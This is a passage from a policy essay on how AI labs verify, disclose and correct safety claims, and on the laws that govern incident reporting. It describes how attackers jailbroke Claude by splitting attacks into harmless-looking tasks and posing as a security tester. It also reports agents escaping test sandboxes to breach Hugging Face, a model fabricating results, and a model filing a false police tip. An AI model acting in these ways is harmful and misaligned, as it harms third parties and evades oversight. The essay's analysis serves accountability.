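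| Public with redactions | The same kinds of material without dangerous prompts, model files or attack details, plus a record of the reasons |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders who try to repeat or break the result |
| Delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

A lab can disclose more about the evidence for a claim than about the method behind it. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial plans and side effects.

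A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. The members would have to describe who might misuse the material and how, estimate the harm, consider safer ways to share the material, choose a level on the ladder and set a date or condition for reviewing the decision. They would then sign a public log entry giving the kind of material withheld and the review date. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

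The review date would prompt a second look, which nothing in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers does. The committee's independence is its weak point, because a company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team when the knowledge is proprietary, although the more serious safety claims still need a named outside reviewer. The committee also rules only on secrecy, so it could agree unanimously that a report is too dangerous to publish even if nobody has checked whether the report is right.

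In the code, Navaie therefore asks separately for an independent attempt to break any major safety claim. To see how common such checks are, Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its central claim.

Because the pilot covered only ten papers, the true share could be as high as 27.8% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Navaie also coded them alone. The measure is biased toward zero, because other teams usually repeat a study after it is published, when the original paper can no longer cite them. The pilot is therefore better evidence that authors seldom arrange a check before publication than that nobody checks their work later. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

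Since checking every claim would be expensive, Navaie suggests choosing some by lottery. If each claim had a 1 in 5 chance of being chosen, a lab that exaggerated ten claims would have about an 89% chance of at least one of them being checked (1 − 0.8^10). The lab couldn't know in advance which claims would be checked, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities that helps readers judge whether the tests support a lab's claim. According to Navaie, it doesn't cover independent attempts to break a result or the registration of test plans in advance. A lab could therefore meet the standard in full without any outsider having confirmed its result.

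### Speed, cost and secrecy

| Method | What it can establish | Speed | Cost | Secrecy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test with private access | What one version of a model did under stated conditions | Often weeks; longer for trials with people | High, because it takes skilled staff and access to the model | Good, unless a tester leaks |
| Hash commitment | That the lab held an exact document by a certain date | Seconds to make, but readers must wait for the document | Almost nothing | Nearly complete until release |
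| Zero-knowledge proof | That a secret file passes a test a computer can run | Slow to build, quick to check | High, because experts must write and audit the testing program | Hides the method but confirms that one exists |
| Disclosure ladder and committee | Who withheld what, why and until when | As fast as the committee meets | Reviewers' time | Set separately for each item |

A lab can also combine the easiest method, publishing a hash, with the most flexible one, outside review. On the day of an announcement, it could publish the hash of its full test report and give the report to AISI. AISI could confirm that the hash matches and state whether the report supports the public claim. Readers would then have an outside judgment of the report, and the lab couldn't rewrite the report unnoticed if it later weakened or strengthened its claim.

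## Whether corrections reach those who saw the claim

A hash can show that a lab has changed its report, but people who acted on the first version still need to hear about it. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected a figure in a public report within a day, but the wrong figure kept appearing in new articles for at least four months.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), posted on November 13, described an attack on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, and got into only a small number of their targets. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers worked for the Chinese state, and believed this was the first documented large-scale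 cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was testing defenses. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The attackers themselves approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with perhaps four to six important human decisions per campaign.

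Claude also made things up and frequently overstated its findings, according to the full report Anthropic released with the post. Claude claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work and presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Many security experts were unimpressed, mainly because they could check so little. Reports on break-ins usually list indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organizations can look for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) pointed out that Anthropic's report had none, so defenders couldn't tell whether the same group had attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticized the withdrawn ransomware paper, made the same complaint to CyberScoop and called the techniques "off-the-shelf". The Stack's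 *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

Other critics attacked the company's motives. After the report alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) argued that the story advertised Claude, because the hackers had preferred it to Chinese models.

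Some of the technical objections were weaker. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler, co-founder of a security company, asking why models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets refusals and nonsense. But 80–90% was Claude's share of the work, and a model can do most of the work while failing often. Claude evidently did, since most of the break-ins didn't succeed.

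Anthropic had shared some of the missing evidence privately. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, testified to Congress on December 17 that Anthropic had notified the affected organizations and taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI labs (House Committee on Homeland Security, hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to warn known victims, but it doesn't help an organization that the attackers reached by another route and that has no agreement with Anthropic.

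Anthropic later became more open. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers later campaigns. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic included indicators of compromise and that security experts largely applauded the publication. Anthropic can evidently publish such details in some cases, though the 2025 investigation may have had constraints that outsiders can't see.

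### A correction at the foot of the page

The original post gave Claude's speed as "thousands of requests per second". On November 14 Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Making 3,000 requests would take almost 17 minutes at three per second, but about a second at the rate first published.

Anthropic recorded the change in a note at the foot of the page, below an entry about an added link. In the note, Anthropic gave the date and both wordings and called the first an error. The correction is clear to anyone who finds it, but someone who read the post on November 13 had no reason to return and scroll to the end.

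The note also leaves out part of the change. A discussion on the forum Tildes, under the same title, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, preserves the original sentence, without the words "At the peak of its attack" that now open it. Besides giving the wrong rate, the first version therefore implied that Claude sustained that rate throughout the attack.

Anthropic did not change the conclusion it had drawn from the figure, that human hackers would find the speed "simply impossible to match". A person typing could not match it, but hackers have long used automatic scanners, and a participant in the Tildes discussion objected that these tools routinely work at such speeds. Another replied that Claude might have been doing research as well as running a fixed scan, which would be more impressive at any speed. The current version of the full report gives the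 lower rate but still refers to "physically impossible request rates" and treats the pace as proof that the model was working autonomously. A lab that corrects a number also needs to check the conclusions it drew from it.

### Where the wrong figure went

Some journalists reported the correct rate almost immediately. Smith's Fortune article, *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'* (2025), quotes the corrected sentence and is time-stamped 9:53 a.m. on November 14, though Fortune may have updated the text later. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Claude AI Used by Chinese-Back Hackers in Spy Campaign* (2025) also includes the corrected sentence, and Information Security Buzz paraphrased it accurately.

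A TechRepublic article, Abdullahi's *Anthropic* (2025), quotes the original sentence. The article also appeared on November 14, so Abdullahi may well have written it before the correction. TechRepublic still hadn't updated the page in August 2026, nine months later.

Some people repeated the wrong figure after Anthropic had withdrawn it, which is more worrying. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* discusses the December 17 hearing, so it was written at least 33 days after the correction, yet it quotes "thousands of requests per second" as Anthropic's description. Lee is chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and was writing for other experts. He used the figure to argue that sharing information between humans was too slow a response. He said an AI making thousands of requests per second had been free to try attacking 30 targets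 for two weeks. His point about the two weeks is fair at any speed, but the corrected rate makes the mismatch between attack and defense look far smaller.

Technology Magazine (2026) printed the old rate in its January issue. On March 24, 2026, 130 days after the correction, *Machine patience defeats human defenders* (2026), an article on an obscure website, described Claude as making "thousands of reconnaissance requests per second". Few people may have read it, but anyone who searches for the attack can find it, and so can an AI system searching on their behalf.

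These examples show that the correction didn't reach some writers, including at least one specialist. They can't show what share of readers it missed, because that would require counting the articles with each version and the people who read them.

Congressional staff avoided the mistake. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Dario Amodei to testify, its letter cited the full report, gave no request rate and mentioned that Claude had fabricated results. Graham's written testimony doesn't contain the wrong rate either. People who worked from the full report seem to have been less likely to make the mistake than those who worked from the summary or the news.

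But new errors appeared around the hearing. Graham's statement described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Michael Coates, another witness, placed them "across the United States" in testimony that the committee released together with *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (2025). Lee then wrote that there were about 30 US targets. Anthropic had never made this claim, so no correction on its website could have addressed it.

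### How "80–90%" hardened

The estimate of Claude's share of the work became broader without anyone making an obvious error. The full report puts it at 80–90% of "tactical operations", which excludes strategic decisions such as choosing the targets. On the first day, Anthropic's own post described it as 80–90% "of the campaign". PC Gamer noticed the difference and couldn't tell whether it was only a change of wording.

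Others dropped the lower end of the range or the human role. Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, kept only the higher number. The law firm Paul, Weiss told clients in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that Claude had executed 80 to 90% of the operation "independently". At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said the attack showed that complex campaigns were now possible with "little to no human interaction".

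Lee also understated the number of human decisions, writing that people had stepped in only four to six times "during the entire campaign". Anthropic had estimated four to six per hacking campaign, and its full report describes separate campaigns against many targets at once. If all 30 attacks had gone through every stage, people would have made 120 to 180 decisions, though the real number is probably lower because most of the attacks failed.

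Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) also dropped the phrase "we believe", calling the incident the first documented case of an AI-orchestrated cyberattack without attributing that judgment to Anthropic. However, the House Committee on Homeland Security's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), used milder wording than Anthropic did, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

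Part of the trouble is that Anthropic never said what the percentage measured. In one example from the full report, Claude works for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Claude did between 86% and 99% of that work if it is measured by time, but the person did nearly all of it if it is measured by decisions about whether to attack. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been. The percentage could hardly settle that question, since it might refer to time, tasks or requests. A wrong request rate is easy to correct because there is a right one, but a vague percentage can be far off before anyone can show that it is false.

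### Reach: who sees the correction

A correction can fail because people never see it, because they see it and still believe the original claim, or because they change their minds but act as before. Research on false news, retracted science and political fact-checks covers all three failures, although the evidence on whether people see corrections is the least direct.

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, involving some 3 million people, for stories that six fact-checking organizations had rated. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people and rarely spread beyond 1,000, while the most successful 1% of false stories reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories tended to be more novel,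 which may be why people passed them on.

The study by Vosoughi and colleagues is weaker evidence about corrections than people often assume. It compared false stories with unrelated true ones, not with their own corrections, and included only stories that fact-checkers had picked. Still, a correction that makes a claim duller, as "often multiple per second" did, plausibly spreads less well because it is less novel. A correction that raises the estimate of danger could spread much better, because it is both new and alarming.

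Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020) came closer to measuring how many people who saw a false claim also saw its correction in *Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites in the 2016 US Election*. They combined a survey with the web-browsing records of about 2,500 Americans. Hardly any of those who had read an article that fact-checkers rated false had also read its fact-check. The records cover only websites, so the readers could have heard a correction from friends or television.

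Science has a more formal correction system, in which journals retract bad papers and mark them as retracted. In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022) tracked online attention to 3,851 retracted papers. Before retraction, these papers had received more attention, including from news outlets, than comparable papers that were never retracted. By the time they were retracted, people had mostly stopped discussing the findings, so the notices came too late to interrupt the spread.

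Researchers often miss retractions. *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the rest may have cited a part of the paper that was still sound, and others were probably written before the notice appeared. Even allowing for that, a permanent public notice reached surprisingly few researchers, though checking the literature is part of their job.

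AI systems can now pass on withdrawn claims too. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked the small model GPT-4o mini to assess each of 217 prominent papers 30 times. Journals had retracted the papers, or they had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores. The team then asked it ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and it answered positively about two thirds of the time.

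In September 2025, MIT Technology Review described a smaller test in which researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers drew on retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones that search the web are more likely to find a retraction notice. But for the espionage report, a search could return Anthropic's corrected post alongside Lee's article and Technology Magazine, and the model would have to identify which figure was current.

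### Belief: what happens when people see it

Psychologists have known since the 1980s that people may remember a correction and still reason from the claim it corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the thick smoke or the explosions. They did so less when the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson, because without one the withdrawn detail was still the best explanation they had.

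Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. Misinformation still affected people's answers after a correction, but the average correlation was only −0.05, so corrections had removed most of its effect on average.

In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) found large benefits from real fact-checks, as opposed to corrections of stories invented for the laboratory. They tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a false claim, the claim followed by its fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing a false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Most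 of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

The experimenters made sure that participants saw the fact-check, so we can't tell from the result whether people would have come across it themselves. But most of this evidence contradicts a common excuse for a lab to keep quiet about a mistake, that "nobody believes corrections anyway."

Corrections about science have a less encouraging record. *A Meta-Analysis of Correction Effects in Science-Relevant Misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) combined 205 effects from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants. The average improvement was 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with no benefit. Corrections worked better on subjects other than health, on issues that weren't politically polarized, and when people already knew both sides. By these standards,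 beliefs about a request rate in a hacking report are fairly easy to correct. Beliefs about whether AI will help terrorists make a virus are harder to correct, and will become more so if opinions about AI risk divide along party lines.

### Decisions: what people do afterward

Correcting a belief doesn't always change a decision. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally but Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) showed Americans fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims during the 2016 campaign. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how favorably they viewed him. This can be rational, because a voter may have many reasons for supporting a candidate. Similarly, a security manager may have good reasons to buy better defenses whether an AI sends three requests per second or 3,000.

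Corrections sometimes lead people to make worse decisions. *Does Correcting Myths About the Flu Vaccine Work?* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2015) reports an experiment in which corrective information reduced the false belief that the vaccine can cause flu, but also reduced the intention to get vaccinated among people who were already very worried about side effects. An AI lab that withdraws one exaggerated claim could similarly lead some readers to dismiss its sound warnings, though a single vaccine study is not enough to assume so.

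An organization's written decisions can outlast the evidence for them. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Trial Retractions on the Healthcare Evidence Ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and the reviews that had used them. They recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials, and 16% gained or lost statistical significance. They also found 157 clinical guidelines that had used reviews with distorted results. A doctor who follows such a guideline may never have heard of the trial, so a notice to the trial's readers would not reach that doctor. If a government bases an AI rule on a lab's claim, the people applying the rule will be in the same position.

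### When reach matters more than persuasion

In a hypothetical case, the lab that makes Heron tells the managers of 1,000 water plants that the model can't get past the password check on their pump controllers. The managers leave the controllers online. A month later, the lab finds that Heron can get past the check, so it has to correct its claim upward.

Suppose a carefully written note at the foot of the original post would reach 5% of the managers and convince 90% of those, while a blunt email would reach 80% and convince 60% of those. In both cases, 80% of the convinced managers would take their controllers offline.

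| | Note at the foot of the post | Email to the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Managers who see the correction | 50 | 800 |
| Managers who believe it | 45 | 480 |
| Managers who disconnect the controllers | 36 | 384 |

The email is less persuasive than the note but protects more than ten times as many plants. Even if the lab rewrote the note until it convinced everyone who saw it, only four more plants would disconnect. The number who act is the original audience multiplied by the share who see the correction, the share of those who believe it and the share of believers who act. The most useful improvement is usually at the stage that loses the most people. Once the email has gone out, better wording becomes worthwhile, because convincing 90% of its readers instead of 60% would protect another 192 plants.

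The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all the managers as alike. The 50 who reread old posts are probably the most careful, and might have disconnected their controllers anyway. If so, the note would have even less effect than the table shows.

### What makes a correction work

Research supports several features of a good correction, some more strongly than others. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, and worse when people had heard the claim repeatedly or a long time had passed before the correction. A lab should therefore correct its own claims, and quickly, as Anthropic did in November 2025.

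A correction should also replace what it removes, as the warehouse experiment suggests. Anthropic gave the right request rate but didn't say how the wrong one got into the post or whether the correction changed the conclusion about autonomy. More detail probably helps, though the evidence is mixed. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of 52 samples, found that detailed corrections reduced false beliefs more than bare denials did, but that false beliefs sometimes persisted more strongly when the correction was detailed.

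Contacting people who have already read the claim is still worthwhile. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, with a "true" or "false" label before, during or after each one. A week later, labels shown after the headline reduced mistakes by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown during it and 5.7% for labels shown before. This is encouraging for corrections, which always come after the claim, but participants in the study saw those labels within seconds of the headline.

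Labs may fear that admitting a mistake will damage their reputation. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) found that after a retraction, citations of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% per year compared with similar papers, but there was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may differ from those who get caught, and a company's investors may be less forgiving than a scientist's peers. Even so, the result gives a lab some reason to announce its error before a critic does.

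The argument for putting a prominent notice at the top of a page, or for sending a direct message to journalists who repeated the claim, is that the correction would reach more of the people who saw the claim. None of these studies compared a notice at the top of a lab's post with one at the foot. The position probably matters, but how much is unknown.

None of these studies tested a claim about what an AI system can do. Most asked the general public about statements that were plainly false, while AI corrections often change a probability, a range or a phrase such as "cannot rule out". Security managers and officials may read more carefully than the public, but experts miss corrections too, as Lee's article illustrates. The largest gap concerns upward corrections. Experiments on withdrawing a false alarm can't establish whether people will accept that something they thought safe is dangerous,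 particularly if they have already put off protecting themselves.

A lab could fill part of this gap the next time it corrects an announcement. If the correction is minor and a delay would endanger nobody, the lab could email it immediately to a random half of its subscribers and leave the rest to find it themselves. A week later, it could ask both groups what they think the model can do and what they have done about it, then send the correction to everyone.

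## What the law requires labs to say and correct

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI labs to disclose some risks and incidents. None of these laws expressly requires a lab to correct an honest mistake in a public announcement. US securities law sometimes requires a correction, but only when the mistake matters to investors.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must report | False statements | Corrections |
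|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A public report at each release; critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | Optional |
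| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same, but incidents go to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Optional |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | A risk report to the EU's AI Office around release; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | Fines for misleading answers to official requests | Updates to the AI Office |
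| US early-access framework | Labs that volunteer | Access to top models up to 30 days before release | The general federal ban on lying to the government | No published rule |
| Rule 10b-5 (US securities law) | Anyone whose statements bear on trading in securities | Nothing routinely | Lawsuits by investors and regulators | Required in some cases |

### California's ban on misleading statements

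SB 53 forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The wording doesn't distinguish between exaggeration and false reassurance, so the ban applies to both.

The ban is narrower than it sounds, though. A catastrophic risk is one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help from the model is enough for biological and chemical weapons, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose the lab that makes Heron, the invented model, exaggerates how much it helps human hackers break into water plants. That claim arguably falls outside the ban because people would direct the attack, while a similar exaggeration about help with a biological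 virus would fall within it.

The ban also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that honestly misreads its tests has therefore not broken the ban, but the law doesn't specify what happens if the lab discovers the mistake and leaves the old post online. Repeating the statement would be riskier, because the lab could no longer claim good faith. After reporting an incident, a developer "may file an amended report", so even a correction to the state is optional.

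Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exemption among the changes. According to another analysis, from the California Legislature, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential. The penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, although the ban itself also covers smaller developers.

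A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk rewards silence, since a lab can comply by never mentioning the risk. The law partly addresses this by requiring large developers to summarize in the release report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. But an executive can still decline to discuss a danger in an interview, and a vague summary may satisfy the law.

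SB 53 handles redactions fairly well. A lab may redact its published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as safety allows, and keep the full version for five years. If someone later disputes the lab's explanation, an investigator can check it against the full version.

### New York and the fight over state laws

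The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, including the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exemption. Its 72-hour deadline is harder to evade because it runs from when the lab has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal decision doesn't gain the lab time. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team on November 17 and had opened registration for large developers.

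Illinois has passed a third law, which defines a reportable incident in the same words. Congress could override all three. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September. Both proposals would displace state AI laws. In early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

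### Europe's rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. Once signatories learn that their model was involved in an incident, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms.

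The code also comes closer than either state law to requiring corrections. Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and they have to update it if they find good reason to doubt that explanation. If Heron's lab reports that the model can't attack pump controllers and then finds that it can, the lab has to tell the AI Office. The requirement mainly covers findings that a model is more dangerous than the lab thought, because finding that it is less dangerous doesn't weaken the case for its safety. The update also goes to the AI Office, so people who read the original announcement may not hear about it.

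The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million. The Commission can also fine a lab for giving it misleading information in response to a formal request, but this power doesn't cover exaggerated blog posts.

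The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from summer 2026, in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have a serious argument that the law didn't apply.

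### Early access for the US government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access only on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that together these steps amount to licensing in practice.

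Outsiders can't tell what the framework requires a lab to say, or whether the lab has to amend its statements later. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. An older federal law still makes it a crime for a lab to knowingly tell the government something false about a material fact in an official matter, even if the lab was free to say nothing.

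The June order also gave labs a reason to understate the danger of their models, because they have seen a competitor lose 19 days of sales. Some critics suspect that labs instead exaggerate the danger to sell their models.

### What a lab owes its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. Rule 10b-5 forbids anyone, in connection with buying or selling a security, to misstate a material fact or leave out one that readers need to avoid being misled. The rule already covered Anthropic's private share sales, but now anyone who trades the stock might sue. The rule can cover a blog post as well as a financial filing, if investors would reasonably rely on the post.

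In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court called a fact material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh how likely it is and how much it would matter. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a case about reports that a cold remedy had destroyed some users' sense of smell, the Court refused to make statistical significance the test of materiality. A lab therefore can't assume that a worrying result from a biology trial is immaterial because it fell just short of statistical significance.

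The Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not break the part of the rule on misleading statements, though a half-truth can. If Heron's lab tells investors that the model "passed" its biology tests but omits that the testers gave up after two hours, the omission may make the statement misleading.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 also have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, so an honest overclaim isn't fraud. But buyers can sue without proving intent over material errors in the documents a company files when it first sells shares to the public.

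#### Correcting and updating

Courts distinguish a duty to correct from a duty to update. A duty to correct arises when a company discovers that one of its statements was false when made. A duty to update would arise when a true statement later becomes false because circumstances change. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago recognized a duty to correct within a reasonable time but rejected a duty to update. Another appeals court accepted a narrow duty to update in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (1997), where investors sued over a published debt guideline that a planned takeover had made obsolete.

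Suppose Heron's lab is a listed company, and each of these statements is material:

| What the lab tells investors on March 1 | What it learns in May | Duty to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Heron broke into the controllers in 40 of 200 attempts | The grading program was faulty, and the true count was 1 | Yes, to correct |
| No other model on sale can do this | A rival has just released one that can | Disputed |
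| Heron can't get past the password check | It could all along, with better instructions | Yes, to correct |
| Heron can't get past the password check | It now can, because of new training | Disputed |
| Heron failed to get past the password check in 200 attempts | It could all along, with better instructions | Probably none, unless the statement was misleading in March |

Repeating the old claim in June would be a new false statement in every case but the last. The last wording is the most accurate of the five and the least likely to create a duty to correct. "We cannot rule out" also makes such a duty less likely. But water plant operators need the news in May just as much, whichever wording the lab chose in March.

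Securities law is a stronger deterrent than California's SB 53 for a large company. If a false claim inflated the share price by $5 and investors bought 100 million shares at that price, they would lose $500 million, which is 500 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. But securities law protects investors, so it is little help when a mistake endangers the public without affecting the share price.

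### What late reporting cost in 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from an isolated test and searched for the answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet from the test environment in late May, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June.

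A report due 15 days after those first signs would have reached a regulator around the middle of June, a month before Hugging Face's announcement. The regulator might have done no more than OpenAI's managers did, but if it had passed on the warning, other labs could have checked their own test environments.

California required no such report, even after the break-in. A state official told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers only a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke the deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lab may need a long investigation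 to establish that an incident meets these conditions, even though a report is meant to start that investigation.

Most of what the public knows therefore came from OpenAI and from investigators whose terms of access it set. The investigators agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. By September, Reuters had also linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May involving a German website. California is now investigating the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama has subpoenaed it. Some of this would have happened even with a prompt report, because the break-in itself was serious.

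OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Anthropic's case was smaller, but the people affected waited longer to be told. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on real websites in an October report. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. In two months, a detective who believed the tip could have wasted a lot of work or put an innocent person under suspicion.

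A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped, because California counts the time only from when the developer discovers an incident. A lab that took 50 days to notice a false tip and another ten to report it would meet a 15-day deadline, but the police would still have waited two months. Labs also have to monitor their models closely enough to notice incidents promptly.

### Telling a regulator is not telling the public

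Like the industry's voluntary reporting tiers, the state laws and the EU code give the most detailed information to the fewest people. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary from January 2027, and New York's office from January 2028, but the summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. The EU code asks labs to publish summaries of their risk reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

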